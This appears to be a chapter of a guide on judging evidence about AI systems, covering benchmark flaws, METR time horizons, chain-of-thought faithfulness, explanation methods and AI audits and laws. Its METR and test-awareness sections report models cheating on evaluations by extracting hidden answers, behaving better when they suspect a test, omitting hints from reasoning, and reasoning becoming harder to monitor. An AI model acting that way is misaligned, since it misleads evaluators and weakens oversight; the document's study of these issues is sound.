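OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The problems included over-strict tests, vague or misleading instructions, and tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

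A score is hard to interpret when tests can both reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks. Some of those passes probably came from lax tests and others from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped this set of tasks after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' change history.

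OpenAI sells coding models, so it has some interest in blaming a test when its models fail. But it had published one of these test sets and endorsed the other, which makes its criticism more credible. The exact percentages are less certain, since the agents and engineers disagreed about dozens of tasks. The first audit also covered only problems that o3 struggled with, so it could not have found many tests that were too easy to pass.

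OpenAI suggests using private tasks written by experienced developers, and graders who judge the whole solution. A software company can do this on a small scale with 50 bugs that its own engineers recently fixed and never published. Fifty trials are too few to measure the failure rate precisely, but this approach would avoid both problems that ruined the public tests.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

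A test can be graded correctly and still report the wrong level of reliability for the buyer's purpose. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, can be misread in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people with relevant expertise to find out how long each task takes.

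METR fits a curve to each model's results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.6, at which the curve predicts success on 81 per cent of one-hour tasks and 66 per cent of four-hour tasks.

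A manager who hears that a model "can do 12-hour tasks" may give it a day's work, even though it would fail half the time. METR warns against this inference and notes that some tasks are worth automating only if success is at least 98 per cent likely. The headline figure fails the third check for contracts that require such reliability.

Reading a horizon for higher reliability off the same curve is not a safe fix. The curve would put the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 20 seconds, but METR holds that nobody can estimate a 99% horizon from the present tasks. The shape of the curve also produces odd results. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon, the best-known figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because the curve has only two adjustable values, so fitting the improvement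 on short tasks forced a steeper fall on long ones.

A model with a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks of a given length can still be consistent on many of them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer may therefore be able to find a class of long tasks that a model does dependably, much as the loan officer could trust the tool for salaried applicants. Running one task many times will not reveal that class, because it doesn't test the model on different work.

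The fourth check is also a problem. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the others. The uncertainty is unsurprisingly large, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) does not take the 12-hour figure literally. She still counts the result as evidence that she had underestimated the pace of progress, which is a more modest use of the number than deciding what to delegate.

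METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. Far fewer than 1 per cent of these tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If 2 per cent were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The two SWE-bench sets show how hard it would be to keep faulty tasks that rare.

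The problem is growing as models improve. METR treats any reading above 16 hours as unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September using five tasks chosen to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Demanding tasks can help answer that question, but five of them can't show how often the model would make mistakes in routine office work.

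### Three values for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed the hidden tests.

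| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Too far beyond the suite's range to be reliable |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. Counting them as successes measures how often the model passes by any means, but few customers want a model that passes by cheating. A company that asks for a bug to be fixed gains nothing from a model that passes the tests without fixing it.

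METR considers none of the three values robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. For a buyer, the first row is closest to an ordinary contract, but it may understate what the model could do with no opportunity to cheat. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

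This is another failure of the third check, and the first step in fixing it is to list the forbidden methods in the contract. Evaluators can then close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. Until they do, they should publish the result under each scoring rule, as METR did. A supplier that reports only one score should be able to explain how it looked for cheating and how it scored any cheating it found.

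### Models that recognise a test

A restaurant that recognises the food inspector can pass every inspection and still have a dirty kitchen on other days. Similarly, AI models that write out their reasoning before they act sometimes write that the situation may be a test, and then behave differently.

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) describes how they trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' reasoning often included statements that they might be under evaluation. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely, and they could not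 rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

This failure of the second check is harder to fix than the others, because running more trials doesn't help. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of real cases but in only 0.1 per cent of cases that it recognises as tests. A trial of 3,000 recognisable cases would produce about three violations. The tester would then report, with high statistical confidence, a failure rate 50 times lower than the real one.

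The concern remains with later models. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment. METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. That reasoning is sound, but it makes a clean test result hard for a buyer to interpret, since the model could be behaving better or its problems could be better hidden. METR thinks testing before release cannot settle the matter without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

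Evaluators can reduce the problem by comparing a system's results on the same case with and without signs that it is a test. An organisation that uses a general-purpose model can mix unmarked cases with known answers into its ordinary work. The skin clinic has less reason to worry, because a system that only classifies photographs does not reason about whether it is being tested. Its maker could still have programmed it to do well on familiar test images, so the clinic should test it with its own photographs.

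### Test sets and records of actual use

Records of real work pass the first two checks almost automatically, since they cover the cases and conditions that matter. They also include difficulties that test designers tend to remove. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can grade, and METR acknowledges that models do worse on messier tasks. Models also do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole.

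In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models inside those companies complete much shorter tasks than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. He also reports that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

His evidence shows that it is risky to plan around a benchmark trend. What the evidence shows about the models is less clear, because the staff decide which tasks to give them. If people hand over harder work as a model improves, its success rate can stay flat. If they keep the difficult jobs for themselves, the record will make the model look better than it is. A fixed test set avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, so it is better for comparing two products or two versions of the same product.

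Usage records are often weakest on the third check, because nobody knows which answers were wrong. Suppose the pharmacy's tool answers 5,000 questions about doses in a year, and staff notice and report only the two mistakes that caused trouble. That looks like an error rate of 0.04 per cent. A senior pharmacist then picks 200 of the answers at random, works out the correct dose for each without seeing the tool's answer, and finds that six were wrong. At that rate, the tool would have made about 150 mistakes in the year, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 320.

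A random sample of real cases checked by an expert combines the advantages of tests and past performance, because the cases come from actual work and the correct answers are known. It can't replace a test before purchase, because patients will already have received the wrong doses by the time the sample reveals the errors. The pharmacy should use a private test set to decide whether to start using the system, begin with the questions where a mistake would do the least harm, and keep sampling. Whenever the supplier updates the model, the pharmacy should repeat the private test and start a new record, because the old one describes a system it no longer uses.

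## Judging evidence from explanations and transparency

The pharmacy's record shows how often its tool gives a wrong dose, but not why. Suppose the tool doesn't use a patient's weight to calculate the dose. This rarely matters for adults, and a sample of 200 answers might include no small children, so the record might not reveal the fault until a child received an adult's dose. Someone who knew how the tool calculated doses could spot the fault at once. Suppliers offer such knowledge as "transparency", but the word can mean disclosure about how they built a system, models simple enough to inspect, or explanations produced after the fact.

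### What each kind of transparency can show

Disclosure is information about a system's training data, intended use, test results and known faults. It is most useful to buyers, regulators and researchers, who can compare it with what they need. The skin clinic, for example, could learn that few of the training photographs showed darker skin, and then test how well the system works on darker skin. Disclosure shows little about why the system gave a patient a particular diagnosis.

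Publishing the code does not solve this. Kathleen Creel, whose work Durán and Pozzi describe, distinguishes knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how the code implements it, and knowing what happened on a particular run. An engineer can have the code of a deep neural network without knowing how the algorithm works as a whole or what happened on a particular run. Durán and Pozzi point out that nobody could stop such a network partway through a calculation and account for the values of all its variables.

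A model simple enough to inspect avoids this difficulty. Suppose a clinic refers a patient to a specialist if a mole is wider than 6 millimetres or asymmetrical, and otherwise sends the patient home. Anyone can follow the rule and see that it is the real reason for a referral. A dermatologist would also notice that it ignores recent changes in a mole, but a patient probably wouldn't, so inspection mainly helps people who know the subject. A clear rule may be inaccurate even after an expert has inspected it, so the clinic still has to test it.

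Explanations produced after the fact are used for systems too complex to inspect. They can help a doctor with a particular patient, which disclosure rarely does. But the explanation is separate from the process it describes, so it can be wrong even when the system's answer is right.

### When an explanation supports warranted trust

Trust is warranted only if it depends on the system's trustworthiness. An explanation can create that dependence only if it is faithful to the system's actual reasoning, the user understands it, and the user can tell good reasoning from bad.

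The clinic's system for recommending creams shows why all three matter. Suppose it chooses the £60 cream because of the manufacturer's name, but the explanation it gives is that the cream suits dry, itchy skin. This is true, but it is also true of the £15 cream. The doctors would have read the same explanation if the system had been impartial, so any trust the explanation produced would be unwarranted.

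Suppose the explanation is faithful but consists of 4,000 numbers, one of which represents the manufacturer. The doctors have the relevant fact but can't find it. If the explanation is instead a plain sentence saying that the system gave weight to the manufacturer, any doctor will see the problem. But a new receptionist could read that the system gave weight to a pale border around a rash, and understand every word, without knowing whether that is a good reason for a diagnosis.

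### Feature attribution and a test of it

Feature attribution is a common way to explain a prediction after it is made. It gives each input a score for how much it contributed. Durán and Pozzi illustrate one such method, LIME, with a system that predicts flu. LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

To get these scores, LIME makes many copies of the patient's record, each with some details removed, and runs the original system on them. It then fits a simple formula that approximates the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real record. This formula is the explanation, and it describes how the system treats records like this one. It may not hold for a very different patient.

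A deletion test can check whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose the system puts the chance of flu at 80 per cent, and LIME attributes 35 percentage points of that to sneezing and 20 to headache. Deleting both symptoms should reduce the prediction to about 25 per cent. If it falls only to 75, the prediction depends mostly on something else, perhaps the name of the surgery that sent the record. The tester should also check that deleting two details LIME scored near zero changes the prediction very little, and repeat the test on many patients.

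The test has two weaknesses. A record with its main symptoms deleted may resemble no real patient, so the system may respond to it erratically. One input can also substitute for another. If the system predicts flu whenever a record lists either sneezing or headache, and a patient has both, deleting only one changes nothing, although both matter. Testers therefore need to delete inputs in combination.

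Another method that Durán and Pozzi describe, QII, measures the joint influence of groups of inputs. In their example, a system classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income. He had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 fell into that class. According to the QII report, the result was due mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, not to his ethnicity or country of origin. This is useful to someone looking for discrimination, but they still have to decide whether being unmarried is a good reason to classify someone as having a low income.

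Durán and Pozzi object that a method such as LIME is itself an algorithm, which could be biased or manipulated. Checking it with another explanation method raises the same doubt about that method, and so on without end. The deletion test stops this regress because it compares the explanation with how the original system behaves. But this partly supports Durán and Pozzi's position, since the explanation now depends on evidence from behaviour, which transparency was supposed to make unnecessary.

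### Whether models disclose the hints they use

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like an ideal explanation because it is in plain words and comes before the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

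In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. If a model switched to that option when given the hint, the hint had probably changed its answer, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and an answer supposedly obtained without permission.

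*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning should not be taken as more candid. The Anthropic team also studied models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and found that they mentioned the hints in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

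Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. It also varied by type of hint, from 79.4 per cent for unauthorised answers to 53.9 per cent for a professor's opinion and only 35.5 per cent for a claim about the model's own previous answer.

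DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, his criterion for acknowledging a hint was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The score also depends heavily on the grader. In Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "80 per cent faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier also describes the hints and the grading rule. In both studies, DeepSeek-R1 often left out something that changed its answer.

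Customers may see even less than the researchers did, because some get only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, which can omit any mention of a hint. Young's rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, mentions of hints appeared in 93 per cent of the reasoning and none of the answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the original text, while Anthropic provided the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings.

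The problem also occurs without artificial exam hints. A model asked separately whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter might give a plausible argument for "yes" both times. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats such contradictions as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. It found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

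### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's answer comes from a huge number of calculations spread across a network, so any account of them in a few sentences has to leave things out. Reasoning can omit the hint and still describe other steps that affected the answer.

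They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases. In those cases, they then replaced all the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent for one model and type of hint. They also generated reasoning repeatedly for the same question. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent for one model, but below 50 per cent for the other two. When the hint was in the metadata, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

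The distinction is sound, but it does little to help someone who has to act on an explanation. A doctor reads only one explanation, not the best of 16. If the explanation for the £60 cream lists three genuine medical reasons but omits the manufacturer's name, it misleads her as badly as a false explanation would, even though it is only incomplete.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) replies instead that reasoning can help catch misconduct even if it is not a full account. METR suspected that Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. It therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some requiring several steps of arithmetic, and paired them with maths problems that the models could not otherwise solve. It also relaxed the standard, so that a model counted as showing its reasoning if it did the arithmetic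 openly, even if it claimed to have dreamt the numbers in the clue.

In 21,272 runs where the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. An automatic detector that read the reasoning correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the cases in which a model had used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those in which it had not. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, so the figures may not apply to ordinary work.

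If misconduct were rare, most of the detector's alarms would be false. For example, if one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, only about one alarm in 40 would be correct. That is good enough to choose runs for a person to review, but not to accuse a model of cheating.

The two sets of results are consistent, because a model can easily omit a simple influence, such as a professor's opinion, but cannot as easily carry out a complicated plan without writing some of it down. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about elaborate misconduct than about the small biases that affect everyday advice.

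### Testing and preserving written reasoning

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) identifies three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all of them.

| How the reasoning misleads | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches its answer first and the reasoning justifies it afterwards | Add a hint that changes the answer | The reasoning does not mention the hint |
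| Writing helps the model to calculate, but the words do not describe the calculation | Remove or corrupt parts of the reasoning | The model's performance does not suffer as it should |
| The choice of words carries a hidden code | Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning | The model does worse |

Passing these tests would not show monitorability, which means that someone can use the reasoning to catch misconduct. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two links with separate limits, one from a model's calculations to its written reasoning and the other from that reasoning to an outside monitor. Davies and Bearman suggest measuring the second link directly by comparing a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that sees only the model's actions. If both catch the same amount of harm, reading the reasoning did not improve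 monitoring.

A model's reasoning can also become harder to monitor. Developers who penalise a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to hide them, and some experimental designs let a model do more of its reasoning in internal states that no one can read as text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

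Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about five indicators: outside access to their models' reasoning, its readability, its faithfulness, how often monitors catch harm, and how much seeing the reasoning helps monitors do so. Each indicator was reported by at least one company, but no company reported all five, and differences in method made the companies hard to compare. The results came largely from the companies' own tests. Davies and Bearman want approved outsiders, such as evaluators and governments, to see the unedited reasoning. They do not recommend giving it to everyone, because rivals could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Most buyers will therefore have to rely on someone else to examine it.

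### What interpretability research can verify

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, so they can check its explanations against more than its words. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to measure how much of a hint's effect on a model's answer passes through its written reasoning. A researcher can give the model the question without the hint, together with the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. If the model then chooses the hinted answer, the hint's influence must have passed through the reasoning. They found that this can happen even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

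Another test they used makes a model unlearn one step of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the small models, at least half of the cases they could evaluate contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. They also used the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate states into words, to trace ideas related to the hint from one layer to the next.

These methods can verify that a particular hint or step affected a particular answer, but not that nothing else did, which a doctor would need to know before taking an explanation as complete. The tests also gave conflicting results. One model did comparatively well when the researchers replaced its reasoning with dots and badly when they made it unlearn steps, while another showed the reverse. Unlearning a step and reading intermediate states require access to the model's internals, so a customer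 who uses a closed model over the internet can't do either.

### Is transparency necessary for trust in medicine?

Many people think that a doctor should not trust a system she cannot understand. Supporters of computational reliabilism reply that a good record and other evidence of a method's reliability are enough to justify trust. Medicine is a hard case for both sides because mistakes can kill and doctors routinely prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work.

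Durán and Pozzi illustrate the reliabilist view with BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical literature and data for possible drugs. It identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. The critics needed to know about the drug, not how the system had found it. New medicines also go through trials and independent review before doctors may prescribe them.

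People usually act on a diagnosis without such a review. Durán and Pozzi consider a system whose cancer diagnoses generally match those of specialists but which tells one patient with cancer that she is healthy. The system is still reliable by the reliabilist's definition, and Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors are entitled to keep relying on it. Its record shows how many such mistakes to expect but not which patients they will affect. A faithful explanation might help. If it showed that the system had based its answer on a pen mark beside a patient's mole, a dermatologist would know to ignore that result.

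The reliabilist can answer that enough tests on photographs with pen marks would have revealed the same fault. The case of ALVINN, an early self-driving vehicle, supports this answer. Its neural network learned to steer on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, and the vehicle swerved erratically when it drove back the other way. This test drive showed that something was wrong before the developer, Dean Pomerleau, examined the network and found that it had learned to look for the ditch. Explanations of this kind make up for tests that nobody has run, so in principle they are not necessary.

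Some of those tests are impossible to run. A clinic that sees ten cases of a rare disease each year would need 300 years to collect the 3,000 needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. For such diseases, an explanation that a specialist can check may be some of the best evidence available. For common conditions with a long record, an explanation adds much less, and an unfaithful explanation could persuade a doctor to accept a mistake she would otherwise have caught.

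A system's track record is also less helpful when a question has no single right answer. Whether a patient should pay more for a cream that is more pleasant to use depends on her preferences, which an error rate doesn't measure. She needs to know which aims the system was built to serve, and her doctor needs to know whether those aims include selling the maker's products.

Even the reliabilist's position requires some transparency, because people can't use a record they can't see. Buyers need to know who tested the system, on which patients and with what results. Warranted trust therefore requires disclosure, at least to whoever vouches for the system, but not a simple model or an explanation of every output. The skin clinic can rely on eczema diagnoses without an explanation if it has the error rates for each group of skin tones. When the system reports a disease the clinic has seen only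 twice, the doctor should treat the diagnosis as only a suggestion, ask for the reasons and examine the patient.

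## Judging audits, certificates and legal duties

The skin clinic can test its system on its own photographs, and the pharmacy can check 200 answers by hand. Most users, such as a patient or a small shop, can't run checks like these. They have to rely on someone else who has tested the system or inspected its maker, so they need a way to judge whether that person's findings are reliable.

### Why more trust is the wrong aim

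The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that nobody should aim for more trust as such, though companies and governments often say they want to increase trust in AI. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim", as O'Neill put it in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much.

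In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill applies this idea to auditing. Surveys of trust do little to help people decide whom to trust. In a 2007 British poll, 90 per cent of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, but a patient still has to judge her own doctor. She needs evidence of his honesty, competence, reliability and motives, and an untrustworthy doctor has every reason to hide his faults.

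People usually get evidence of someone's trustworthiness by dealing with them repeatedly. They can't do this with distant institutions whose work they don't understand, so they need indirect evidence, such as an audit. O'Neill holds that any system of accountability should give the organisation a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use. Medical consent forms often fail to provide usable evidence. The doctors who hand them out are probably trustworthy, but the forms are so complex that patients can't tell. Simple evidence can also fail. School league tables that count exam passes are easy to read, but they give a pass in every subject the same weight.

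O'Neill also points out that polls showed trust falling over the same decades in which accountability became stricter. This is the weakest part of her case, because many other things changed then too. By her own standard, the fall might also be an improvement, if people stopped trusting institutions that didn't deserve trust.

Her argument leaves a problem for AI, because a technical audit report may be as hard to read as a consent form. Non-experts can partly avoid this by judging the audit instead of the system. For example, a shop owner who can't assess how a company trained its model can still find out who paid the auditor.

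### Five questions about any assurance

1. Who pays the assessor? The audited company usually does, which gives the assessor a reason to keep it happy. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about as much from selling Enron other services in 2000 as from auditing it. Enron collapsed the next year.
2. What access did the assessor have? Someone who read only the company's policies can't know whether its staff follow them, and someone who tested only the public product can't know what the company removed from it.
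3. Which contract did the assessor check? An assessor may check how a product performs, how a company manages its work, or whether it keeps its own rules.
4. Can outsiders read the result? A certificate without a report hides what the assessor left out.
5. What follows from failure? If nothing does, the company has little reason to fix what the assessor finds.

### Six assurances compared

The table applies these questions to six assurances that a supplier might mention in 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and independent firms certify companies against it. Conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system must pass under the EU AI Act. Illinois SB 315 will require the largest AI developers to have a yearly audit, and California will keep a register of AI auditors. The last two assurances are voluntary. Six AI companies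 signed an accord at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

| Assurance | Who pays | Access | Contract checked | What outsiders can read | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (available now) | The company | Records and staff, within the scope the company chose | Whether the company manages AI as the standard requires | Usually the certificate but not the report | The company does not get the certificate, or loses it |
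| EU conformity assessment (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider | Full, but often the provider assesses itself | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | A declaration and, for many systems, a database entry | A ban on sale, and fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | The developer | All materials the auditor reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | Whether the developer follows the Act and its own safety framework | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
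| California register (from January 2029) | Usually the audited company | Whatever the company allows; the report must list gaps | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | The auditor's details; the report goes to the audited company | The auditor can lose its registration for misconduct |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Presumably the company, since the government appoints no auditor | Each company arranges it with its auditor | Whether the company's safety controls work as intended | The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board | The committee must see that staff fix the problem; there is no legal penalty |
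| Embedded evaluators (pledged September 2026) | Ask the company | Inside the company; ask which models they may test | Ask for their written terms | Ask whether they can publish without permission | No law requires the evaluation; ask whether they can delay a release |

Most audits, certificates and legal duties offer a buyer little at the end of 2026. In July, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Before the relevant deadline, a supplier's claim that its system "meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements" may be true, but the Act does not yet require the supplier to prove it.

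The ISO/IEC certificate is available now but, like the European standard on quality management, it covers how a company works, not how good its product is. If the maker of the skin clinic's system had one, the certifier would have checked that the maker had a procedure for assessing risks to patients and that staff followed it. The system could still have recommended the £60 cream. A company can also have just one of its divisions certified, so buyers should read the scope on the certificate. They should also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company adopted and its reasons for leaving others out. The certificate also doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act.

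Conformity assessment comes closer to what a buyer wants because it concerns a particular system. The requirements cover areas such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. But for most of the sensitive uses, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the lender in the earlier example would receive a declaration that the supplier had signed about its own tool. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, examine some biometric systems and many medical devices. The lender will also have to follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

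### Auditing a company against its own rules

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. The law covers companies that train the most powerful models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the audits confirm "compliance with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

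The Illinois law is strong on auditor independence and access. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must also have proven competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill than the one the governor signed, adds that the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Under that version, the auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer still chooses the auditor, and nothing in that version prevents it from choosing a more lenient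 one the following year.

The contract is narrow because it covers only catastrophic risks, which the earlier text defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. An audit of how a developer handles such risks is useful to governments and the public, but the pharmacy can learn almost nothing from it about wrong doses, even if the pharmacy's tool runs on that developer's model.

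The fines are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any developer the law covers. Publishing the audit report may do more to change behaviour, because the report has to describe any material departures from the rules, and customers and journalists can read what remains after redaction.

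### Who checks the auditors

From 2029, California will require auditors to register before selling an audit of whether a company has the AI controls it needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The act does not require any company to have an audit. A related law, SB 813, which the governor signed on the same day, sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance, CIO Dive reports.

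Registered auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final act bans this only during the audit. For readers, the most useful rule is that an audit report must describe its limits, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any gaps in access. Under the law, the report goes only to the audited company, so a buyer has to ask the supplier for it.

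The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, and buyers should take the notice seriously. Registration shows that an auditor has supplied certain information and accepted certain duties, but not that the auditor is any good. California will learn of misconduct partly from reports by the public, who may not know what a good audit looks like. O'Neill sees no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians. In a lecture on the website of the Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative, she says that measures against betrayal must themselves depend on trust at some point. More layers of checking can still help if each layer is easier to judge than the one below. For example, an auditor's conflicts of interest are easier to judge than a neural network.

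### The accord and the embedded evaluators

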